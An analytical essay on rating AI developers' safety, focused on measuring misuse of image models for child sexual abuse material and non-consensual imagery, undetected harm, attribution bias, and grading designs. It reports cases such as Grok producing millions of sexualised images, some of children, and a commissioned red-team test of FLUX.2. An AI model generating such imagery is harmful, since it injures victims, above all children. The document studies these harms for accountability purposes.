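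A range this wide is often too imprecise to rank two developers. If a second release added between 100 and 600 incidents, the rater can't justify saying which release did more harm. If the second added between 5 and 40, the rater can say that the first added more recorded misuse, but not how many times more.

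## Allowing for harm that goes undetected

An estimate of the harm a release added has to start from recorded misuse. Detection is uneven, so a raw count can rank developers in the wrong order. In 2025, for example, a raw count made Amazon look like the worst AI company in America for CSAM.

### Amazon and the CyberTipline

US companies that find suspected CSAM on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. AI-related reports rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of its reports contained information that investigators could act on.

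Amazon compared the data it collected for training its models with a database of known abuse images. The company told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. It had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives, so an unknown number of the 1.1 million reports did not concern abuse.

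| Subject of the 2025 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or otherwise processing abuse files with AI, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | over 133,000 |
| Users attempting to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, without Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
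| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | over 3,000 |

Under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, The New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and OpenAI was second with 75,000. Only about one report in 200 concerned users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* in January 2026 that few people outside NCMEC and Amazon could have known this. The reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set.

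Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out that these numbers made Amazon's products look uniquely prone to generating CSAM, when the company was trying to keep such images out of its models. A rater who counted reports would have given Amazon the worst grade for scanning most aggressively, a precaution that a process measure rewards.

Amazon's count reflects how much data it collected and how loosely it set the scanner, as well as its diligence, so it doesn't prove that Amazon was the most careful company either. Google and OpenAI also scanned their training data and reported what they found. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that the other companies' reports were few but contained more useful detail.

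Pfefferkorn also wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. That claim now looks too strong, because NCMEC's later breakdown leaves about 330,000 reports when Amazon's are excluded, nearly five times the total for 2024. Some of that increase may come from companies searching more thoroughly, but the breakdown can't show how much.

### Why some misuse is easier to find

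Companies filed about 99% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 filed any that year, and five of them accounted for over three-quarters of the total. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home will appear in these figures only if they upload the results to a service whose owner looks for such material.

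Hosted providers, by contrast, publish figures on their own abusers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, up from 75,000 a year earlier. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, so the total is not a count of offenders. A rater also can't tell from the totals whether OpenAI had more abusers, more users or better detection.

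Companies that find abusive images often fail to say that AI made them. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the reporting companies labelled just over 11,000 that way. Even if the staff agreed with all of those labels, the companies labelled only about 7% of the files the staff identified.

The abuse of Grok was unusually easy to count because xAI's model posted its images publicly on X. Over 24 hours in early January 2026, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised or "undressed" images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour.

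Public posting also made random sampling possible. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of those showed children. The second estimate is based on only about 100 images, so the true figure could be a fifth higher or lower by chance. The New York Times (2026) arrived at a lower total of 1.8 million because it counted conservatively and included only images of women, and this choice of what to count affected the total far more than sampling error did.

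Nobody could sample the images people made on Grok's own website in the same way, because xAI did not intend them to be public. Wired learned of some because Google had indexed them, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*. Detection rates can therefore differ widely between ways of using the same company's model.

Hotlines find more of the kinds of material they search for. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and on what the public reports.

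Incident databases, and the AI Safety Index's incident entries, depend heavily on the press. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, using three databases that rely mostly on English-language sources, and warns that it probably under-represents regions with little English-language coverage. Companies' own disclosures seldom fill the gaps in press coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Large Western firms attract English-speaking reporters, but abuse of a small Chinese developer's model in a country with few reporters may never reach a database.

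The entries also differ greatly in size. The OECD's incident monitor has a single entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), for Grok's 3 million images. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched another database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

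Finding an image is also not enough to identify its source. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that neither the developer nor the organisation using the system was known in 9.4% of recorded incidents, and that 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes.

Some biases can make open-weight developers look worse. Some open image tools write the model's name into the file, so an investigator may identify Stable Diffusion more easily than a hosted service that adds no label. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that whenever the tool behind a fake nude image was known, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Abusers may prefer such tools, or reporters may find them easier to identify. A rater who assumes that abusers prefer them could blame open-weight developers for too many of the unidentified cases.

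### From recorded cases to actual cases

A simple model separates finding misuse from identifying whose model was involved:

recorded cases = actual cases × detection rate × attribution rate

The detection rate is the share of actual misuse that anyone finds and records. The attribution rate is the share of those detected cases that investigators trace to the right developer. Here is an invented example:

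| Developer | Actual cases | Detection rate | Attribution rate | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Hosted | 1,000 | 30% | 95% | 285 |

People misused the open-weight model ten times as often, but the hosted developer's record looks 14 times worse. If the rater knew the detection and attribution rates, it could divide the recorded cases by them to recover the actual numbers. In practice, the rater might know only that the detection rate for the open-weight model is between 0.1% and 10%. With the same attribution rate, 20 recorded cases could then mean between 1,000 and 100,000 actual ones.

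Working out which developer had more misuse is easier than estimating how much each had. The hosted developer has 14 times as many recorded cases, so the open-weight developer had more actual cases if each of its cases was less than a fourteenth as likely to be recorded and attributed to it as one of the hosted developer's. In the example, the chances are 0.2% and 28.5%, which differ by a factor of more than 140. A rater whose estimate of that factor was off by up to ten times would still rank the two correctly.

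Under the model, a clean record can also be weak evidence that misuse is rare. If each case of misuse has a 0.2% chance of entering the record, a developer whose AI model people misused 500 times should expect one recorded case. If the cases come to light independently, the chance that none is recorded is more than one in three.

The formula assumes that every recorded case is real and concerns misuse of the developer's model. Amazon's reports meet neither condition. A rater who divided 1.1 million by the hosted developer's 28.5% would wrongly estimate almost 4 million crimes from irrelevant reports. The rater has to remove false and irrelevant reports before correcting for missing ones.

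### Hospitals that scan more

Hospitals ran into this problem with blood clots, a common complication of surgery. American health authorities published how often each hospital's patients developed clots, but some hospitals scanned for them far more often than others. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this difference distorted the published rates, using Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals.

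They sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients. The lowest group performed 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for patients' risk. The highest group performed 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality were slightly better at giving preventive treatment (95.5% of the time against 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate would have tended to avoid those with more signs of quality.

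Doctors may also scan more where patients have more clots, so scanning may not explain the whole difference. But the figures give a good reason not to correct for effort by simple division. The group that scanned least recorded roughly one clot for every six scans and the group that scanned most recorded one for every twelve, presumably because the extra scans went to patients with weaker symptoms. Dividing clots by scans would make the heaviest scanners look twice as good as the lightest. Dividing recorded misuse by the hours spent searching for it would likewise make the most studied developers look better than they should, since investigators find the most obvious cases in the first few hours.

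Clot rates nevertheless became part of a programme that affects up to 2% of a hospital's Medicare payments, according to *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care*. Some doctors defend the measure only for its original purpose of helping hospitals find their own problems.

In *What do you do when evidence changes?*, an official at the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, says its clot measures mostly check whether patients received preventive treatment. That avoids the scanning problem. But according to MDedge, Edward Livingston, an editor at JAMA, warned that the high treatment rates might include many patients who were unlikely to benefit, because the measures relied on old guidelines that overestimated the treatment's value. Process measures for AI developers could also reward practices whose value was overestimated in old guidelines.

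### Adjusting for size and attention

Financial raters have tried to correct for unequal press coverage with formulas. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG, 2026) scores companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and marks them down for controversies in the news. Because the press writes more about large companies, LSEG gives each controversy a weight of 0.33 for large companies, 0.67 for medium-sized ones and 1 for small ones. Three controversies at a large company therefore count about as much as one at a small company.

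Another LSEG method replaces the three fixed weights with a regression that estimates how controversy scores rise with market value, then removes that effect. It also corrects for how often the press reports each kind of event. A company needs about 16 recent competition controversies to reach the worst score in that category, but little more than one for child labour.

These corrections are easy to make and apply the same published rule to every company. But large companies may cause more controversies because they do more business, so a formula that removes the whole effect of size can discount some real harm along with the excess publicity.

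Company size would also be a poor guide to how much of the harm from AI models is detected. Alibaba is a very large company, so LSEG's weights would discount recorded abuse of its Wan video models by two-thirds. But people can download Wan and run it privately, which makes abuse harder to detect, so a correction for undetected harm should count each recorded case more heavily.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a count of deepfake incidents more directly. It estimates how many tools were in circulation from the stars that users had given eight popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. It estimates public attention from Google searches for "deepfake". Neither measure is a good proxy for what a rater needs, because people star projects they never use, and they search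 for deepfakes partly because abuse has increased. Adjusting for attention may therefore remove some of the real increase in abuse from the count. Abraham and colleagues found such models inadequate for determining risk, and propose that experts use the results as one input to their judgement.

### Searching equally hard

A rater can tackle the problem earlier by looking equally hard for misuse of every model. The rater would choose the sites, search terms, languages and number of hours in advance, then use the same ones for models nobody has complained about as for notorious ones. Kamachee and colleagues came close to this when they ran the same kinds of search for ten families of video models. The main drawback is the staff time required, much of which will be spent looking for misuse of obscure models and finding none.

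Searching equally hard for harm from each model does not guarantee finding the same share of it, though. An hour spent searching English-language sites will reveal more about a model that Americans use than about one whose users mostly write in Chinese. Searching also won't uncover pictures that someone keeps on his own computer.

For open-weight models, the rater can also take a random sample of the derivatives on public platforms. This method depends less on publicity, because the sample can include derivatives that no journalist has written about. However, classifying each derivative is laborious, and the rater often has to rely on a vague name and description.

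If a rater checks 300 randomly chosen derivatives of a model on a platform and none appears to be for abuse, the rater can be 95% confident that the true share on that platform is below about 1%, provided the checks are accurate. An absence of news stories doesn't support any such limit. But the sample covers only what the platform still hosts, so a platform that removes abusive derivatives quickly will make the original developer look better. The sample also misses derivatives that people share privately, as *Deepfakes on Demand* acknowledges of its own count. The method also can't compare an open-weight developer with a hosted one whose model has no public derivatives.

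### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of cases:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Suppose a hotline records 200 cases of abuse with a certain model, researchers record 150, and 30 cases are on both lists. The researchers found 30 of the hotline's 200 cases, or 15%. If they also found 15% of all cases, the total is 1,000. The two lists contain 320 different cases, so 680 would be on neither list.

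The calculation requires the two lists to be compiled independently. If the hotline had tipped off the researchers about another 30 of their 150 cases, the overlap would be 60 and the estimate would fall to 500. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, describes a planned estimate that failed for this reason. The dataset already contained records copied from the two global lists that its compilers meant to compare it with, so the overlap would have reflected only the copying, and more elaborate statistics could not have corrected for that.

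Lists of AI misuse have similar connections. The main incident databases draw on much of the same news, and Allmendinger and colleagues had to merge duplicate entries across them. NCMEC passes its reports to the police, so a hotline list and a list of prosecutions aren't independent either. Someone also has to recognise when the same case appears on both lists, which for CSAM means comparing image fingerprints that few raters may hold.

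Better lists can produce useful estimates. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used overlapping reports to estimate that existing records include 62% to 81% of deaths on the route. Even there, a database that noted only the first few sources for each event could have made the overlap look too small. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the misuse of an AI model. Any such estimate would leave out images that their makers never share, because those images cannot appear on either list.

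Surveys of victims can find some cases that no hotline or newspaper records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made NCII of them. At that rate, a population of 10 million would include 220,000 victims. A rater could compare that number with recorded cases to estimate a detection rate for NCII in general. Such surveys are expensive, since about 10,000 interviews would find only 220 victims, and a few mistaken answers can distort such a small percentage. Some victims never learn that the images exist, and few could say which model made them, so a rater can't use a survey to compare developers.

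### Comparing like with like

A rater can remove some of the bias by comparing open-weight image models only with other open-weight image models, and hosted services only with other hosted services. This takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't show whether open or hosted models lead to more abuse, which is what many readers most want to know.

Detection still differs within each group. Amazon and OpenAI both host models, yet their CyberTipline totals measured different things. Oh compared Grok with other sites over the same 24 hours, but a site that delivers images privately would still have looked better than X. Open-weight models differ in how often their images carry a label and in which languages their users write.

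The closest comparison is between a developer's records in consecutive years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias affects both years equally. If investigators always find 1% of cases and recorded cases double, then actual cases have doubled too.

However, detection can change suddenly. Online platforms reported 8,480 cases of child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which attributes the increase to a new law requiring such reports. A rater would be wrong to read this as a twelvefold rise in trafficking. Before using a trend, the rater should check for new laws, reporting forms and detection tools.

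### Reading silence as missing data

When nobody has recorded any misuse of a model, the rater can leave the entry blank instead of entering zero. Abraham and colleagues take this view of AI incidents in general, treating the lack of records as "absence of evidence" that may only reflect poor detection. Mengesha and colleagues go further and give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The range of 1,000 to 100,000 cases in the invented example is exactly at that limit.

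LSEG treats a lack of recorded controversies more generously, giving such a company 100 out of 100. This score cannot raise the company's combined ESG score, but the company avoids a penalty and so still has an advantage over any rival whose scandals were reported in the newspapers.

If raters leave blanks, a rating may give little information about most developers. Blanks can also favour developers whose models are hardest to monitor, because they get a blank while a hosted competitor that publishes its abuse reports gets a number. A rater can reduce these problems by recording whether anyone searched for misuse, and how. Finding nothing in twenty hours of searching in English and Chinese is weak evidence of low misuse, but a blank left because nobody has searched is no evidence at all.

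A developer's failure to disclose information deserves different treatment from a lack of news coverage, because a developer can publish its own policies but can't control what newspapers investigate. When LSEG looks for a company policy and finds no public information about it, it reasonably scores the company as if the policy didn't exist. Even without usage logs, an open-weight developer can say how many complaints of abuse it has received and what it did about them, and a rater can fairly count a refusal to answer against it.

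## Turning the evidence into a grade

Suppose a rater has scored each of three open-weight developers from 0 to 100, once for process and once for outcomes. A high outcome score means the rater found little misuse, after allowing for attribution, substitutes and the model's popularity.

| Developer | Process | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

Developer A prepared its release carefully, but many people abused its model. Developer B took few precautions and has a fairly clean record, while Developer C is in the middle on both. The rater could ignore outcomes, average the two scores, or publish them as separate grades. It could also treat misuse as a reason to re-examine the process score, or as a cap on the grade. Any of the three developers can come first, depending on the design.

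### Leaving outcomes out or averaging them in

A rater who grades only process ranks A first, C second and B third. The rater can give this grade on the day of release, it doesn't depend on luck, and the developer can see from each lost point what to change. But A's score would stay at 80 no matter how many people abused its model, even if the abuse suggested that its filtering had never worked. Reported safeguards were a poor predictor of explicit use of the ten video models, so a process-only grade may mostly reward good documentation.

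If outcomes carry a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the average is:

grade = (1 − w) × process + w × outcomes

If outcomes carry a weight of w, A scores 80 − 50w, B scores 40 + 30w, and C scores 60 whatever the weight. A leads when w is below 40%, C leads between 40% and two-thirds, and B leads above two-thirds. A and B tie at 50%, with 55 points each, behind C. No research has established which weight is right.

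A fixed weight is at least public, whereas the Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer choose the weight privately. But the influence of outcomes also depends on how widely the rater spreads the outcome scores. If a more cautious rater used the same evidence to score A at 45 and B at 65 on outcomes, A would lead until outcomes carried 57% of the weight instead of 40%.

An average also lets a developer offset abuse of its models with better documentation. If outcomes count for 30% of the grade, A could make up for a ten-point fall in its outcome score by gaining just over four points on process, perhaps by publishing a longer technical report.

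### Separate grades, triggers and caps

The rater can avoid choosing a weight by publishing both grades. Someone who wants to know about harm can look at the outcome grade, and a firm choosing a supplier can look at the process grade. An error in one grade also does not affect the other. But many readers want a single ranking and will combine the grades themselves, probably with equal weight. Companies will also quote whichever grade suits them, so A will advertise its careful preparation and B will advertise its clean record.

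With a trigger, misuse never changes the grade directly. If a developer's outcome score falls below a threshold, such as 40, the rater re-examines the developer's preparation, asks for more documents, and lowers the process score only if it finds a fault. A's outcome score of 30 would start such a review. If A's filter worked as described, A keeps its process score of 80 and stays in first place. If the filter missed most of the sexual images and the rater cuts A's process score to 55, C moves into first place.

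A false alarm wastes only some staff time, so the rater can open a review on weaker evidence than it would need for a penalty, such as specialists' reports that offenders favour a particular model. But reviewers who know about the abuse may judge the developer's preparation too harshly, and a developer will never face a review if nobody detects the misuse of its model. The rater could reduce both problems by adding a few randomly chosen developers to each round of reviews without telling the reviewers which ones.

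A cap prevents a company from holding a high grade while people are abusing its model on a large scale, however well the company prepared. If the rater limits any developer with an outcome score below 40 to a grade of 50, developer A drops from 80 to 50 and falls behind C. But A would get 80 with an outcome score of 40 and only 50 with a score of 39, and no rater can measure misuse that precisely. The cap also weakens A's reason to take care, because A would get 50 whether its process score was 80 or 50.

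A cap should therefore require evidence at the highest of the five levels, meaning that a court or a published forensic analysis has identified the exact model. Very few cases of abusive imagery meet that standard, so the cap would rarely apply to image models.

### If B's clean record is wrong

B's 70 may result from poor detection. Perhaps most of B's users write in a language the rater did not search, and a full record would have given B a 20. The table shows how each design ranks the developers in either case.

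| Design | B's outcome score is 70 | B's outcome score is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | A 80, C 60, B 40 | A 80, C 60, B 40 |
| Average, outcomes 30% | A 65, C 60, B 49 | A 65, C 60, B 34 |
| Average, outcomes 60% | C 60, B 58, A 50 | C 60, A 50, B 28 |
| Separate grades | Process: A, C, B. Outcomes: B, C, A | Process: A, C, B. Outcomes: C, A, B |
| Trigger, if reviews find no fault | A 80, C 60, B 40 | A 80, C 60, B 40 |
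| Cap of 50 | C 60, A 50, B 40 | C 60, A 50, B 40 |

A weighted average gives the same ranking in both cases if outcomes carry less than half the weight. If they carry between half and two-thirds, C stays first but B may be second or third. Above two-thirds, B could be first or last, so readers learn almost nothing about B from the rating.

If the grades are separate, the doubt affects only the outcome ranking. The rater can report B's score as "20 to 70" and leave B out of that ranking.

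The trigger and the cap both look stable here, but this is partly luck. B already has the lowest process score, so a bad review could not lower its rank. If the rater had set the cap at 35 instead of 50, A's score would drop to 35. B would then rank ahead of A if B's record was really clean, and tie with A if it was not.

The trigger is probably the best use of such uncertain evidence, and it works well alongside separate grades. The rater can publish everything it knows about misuse but change the process grade only when it finds that the developer did something wrong.

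### Scoring the response to misuse

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, but it can still respond to abuse of it. A rater should score that response separately from the developer's preparation for release. Otherwise a company could release a model carelessly and then recover its process grade by answering complaints well. The table lists four things to look for, with examples of strong and weak evidence for each.

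| What the developer does | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for abuse of its models | Where and when it searched, and what it found | A statement that it monitors the community |
| Takes reports from outsiders | How many it received, how fast it replied and what it did | An email address |
| Acts with platforms | How many removals it asked for, and how many platforms agreed | A licence that forbids abuse |
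| Changes the next release | The same outside test of the old model and the new one | A promise to keep improving |

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) covers all four. The company says it watches for abuse in the open developer community, asks websites and businesses that misuse its models to take material down, bans offenders where it can, and runs an email hotline, but it gives no figures for any of these measures.

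Black Forest Labs has better evidence about its new models. Before releasing the five open-weight models in its FLUX.2 family, it had an outside firm, Cinder, try to make them produce CSAM and NCII. Over nearly 4,000 prompts, Cinder found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as in other popular open-weight models. However, Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and acknowledges that it could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive modification. The company also reports that its training against abuse removed 77–98% of the vulnerabilities, but it measured this against earlier drafts of the same models, not the previous generation. It deserves partial credit for the new release and only a little for the rest.

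### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a useful guide to what a developer can do after release. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on incidents and monitoring are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted.

Signatories must monitor their models for as long as they offer them. The suggested methods include setting up anonymous reporting channels and watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use. An open-weight developer could do all of this without usage logs. To find serious incidents, signatories must also review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and people who modify the model where to report harm.

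A signatory that learns its model led to serious harm, even indirectly, must report it to the EU's AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a violation of fundamental rights. Most cases of abusive imagery would probably fall under the 15-day rule. The first report must give the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the evidence that the model was involved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, adds an analysis of the cause.

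Raters could ask developers for the same information, but they cannot rely on seeing the official reports because the chapter doesn't require companies to publish them.

The code is weaker on abusive imagery than on the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions CSAM and NCII only as examples for companies to consider when they list their models' risks. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) overstates what the code demands when it says that the charity's advice helped secure a requirement to treat CSAM as a systemic risk.

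Under the chapter's definition, monitoring also ends when the developer retires the model from the market. That makes sense for a hosted model, because people can no longer use it. But people kept downloading copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway took it down in 2024. A developer in that position could stop monitoring a model that offenders still preferred.

Few open-weight developers have to follow these rules, because the chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would qualify. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed Mistral and Black Forest Labs as signatories, but not Meta, Stability AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

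Black Forest Labs signed the code but may not have to do any of the monitoring, because it makes image generators and may have no model advanced enough to qualify. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act where it covers them, but they can show their compliance in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules, including by ordering recalls. A rater should therefore give no credit for a signature alone and should check whether the company does what the code describes.

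### What Safety by Design signatories report

Thorn's Safety by Design commitments deal directly with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and several open-weight developers have signed them. Signatories promise to clean their training data, test whether their models can produce CSAM, publish what they did to prevent abuse, remove harmful tools from their services, and keep studying how people misuse their models. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual progress report, describes what eleven companies said they had done by April 2025.

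Thorn did not check the companies' answers, and it listed remaining gaps only for companies that agreed to that analysis. CivitAI, Mistral and two smaller firms, Invoke and Metaphysic, have such lists, while Google and OpenAI do not. A rater who counted the listed gaps would penalize companies for letting Thorn look for them.

The entries contain much more information about hosted services than about downloaded models. Invoke, which offers its image-generation software in hosted and downloadable versions, sent NCMEC 3,302 reports about attempts to make CSAM. All of them came from the hosted version, because Invoke cannot collect figures from the downloadable one. Mistral relied on users to report abuse of its open models and had received no reports. It had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs, which supplied its image generator, had done to prevent abuse.

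CivitAI had more evidence to present because it hosts the model files. It had removed 258 models optimised for making CSAM. But it did not test new models before hosting them, so it could miss a harmful model until a user complained.

Stability AI reported that from April 2024 to April 2025 it sent 13 reports to NCMEC and received no complaints from users about its models and CSAM. Yet offenders still favoured Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the middle of that period. Stability AI may not have counted that version as its own, because Runway released it. Even if it did, the lack of complaints would be weak evidence, since offenders have no reason to complain and victims rarely know which model someone used. A rater can credit Stability AI for publishing the complaint count but should not treat it as a sign of little abuse.

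Stability AI also says that its openly released models do not mark their images as AI-generated, although its hosted service does. Thorn found that almost no open releases mark their images. It argues that open-weight developers should clean their data, take reports and document misuse testing as they would for a closed model.

### How a scheme goes wrong

Developers may stop looking for abuse if every case they find lowers their grade. If C searches for misuse of its own model and publishes the results, its outcome score might drop from 60 to 40. With outcomes at 30% of the grade, that lowers C's grade by six points. A rater should suspect this problem if developers disclose fewer cases while hotlines and researchers find as many as before.

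One safeguard is to exclude from a developer's outcome score any case it was the first to disclose, but still count the case in the public total. A company could exploit this by announcing a case the day before a newspaper does, but the public would at least learn of it sooner. The EU code similarly states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, suggests that companies report what they find in training data and red-team tests separately from abuse by users. Doing so would have prevented much of the confusion over Amazon's 1.1 million reports.

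If the rater relies on raw counts of abuse, popular models will rank lowest. One sign of this problem is an outcome ranking that looks like the download ranking in reverse. The rater can correct for popularity by comparing each model's share of recorded abuse with its share of ordinary use, as Kamachee and colleagues did for video models. A model with 60% of ordinary use and 45% of recorded abuse has a ratio of 0.75, while one with 2% of ordinary use and 8% of abuse has a ratio of 4. The rater should publish the raw counts too, because the first model still accounts for more harm in total.

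Small developers may get scores based on no data. Identical outcome scores for several little-known companies suggest that nobody searched for evidence about them. The rater should set a minimum number of hours to search for evidence on each developer, and mark a developer "not rated" if the search was shorter. Thorn's *Three-Month Report Card* (2024) similarly separated commitments a company had not started from those that did not apply to it. Small companies can also lose process points because they lack the staff to write long reports. The EU code lets them give less detail, and a rater could offer them a short standard form.

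Old incidents can hold a grade down for years, even after a developer has released several better models. The rater could halve the weight of each incident every two years, so that after six years it counts for an eighth of its original weight. The halving should start only when the developer stops offering the model. Otherwise, a company could keep supplying a badly abused model while its old incidents lost weight. The incidents should stay in the public record at full weight, because the harm to the victims has not lessened.

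A single incident can also decide a grade. If one incident accounts for 50 of the 70 points that A lost on outcomes, A's outcome score would be 80 without it. With outcomes given half the weight, A's grade would rise from 55 to 80, moving A from behind C to well ahead of it. The rater should calculate each grade with and without the developer's largest incident and publish both results. But it should not automatically cap how much one incident counts. Grok's estimated 3 million sexualised images appear as one entry in the OECD's monitor, and they ought to matter more than a dozen minor cases.

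Raters will also make factual mistakes, so developers need a right of reply. The rater could send each company the evidence about it three weeks before publication, correct any errors, and print the company's response beside the grade. A reply should change a score only if the company supplies documents to support it. The Future of Life Institute already has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and accepting undocumented replies would mean relying even more on companies' word.

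The apparent mix-up in the institute's index shows why companies' replies are not enough to catch errors. Alibaba had little reason to object to an entry that credited it with another company's emergency drill, but Z.ai might have noticed that its drill was missing. Raters should therefore also let competitors and the public challenge entries. They should list every change they make after a company replies, so that readers can see whether companies are persuading raters to give them higher grades.

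Finally, the rater should publish a sensitivity check, which shows how the ranking changes under other reasonable assumptions. It should vary the weight on outcomes and move each uncertain score to both ends of its range. For example, if outcomes carry 35% of the weight, A scores 62.5 and C scores 60. Either raising the weight to 45% or lowering A's outcome score from 30 to 20 puts C ahead. The rater has no good reason to prefer one of these assumptions to the others, so A and C should get the same letter grade.
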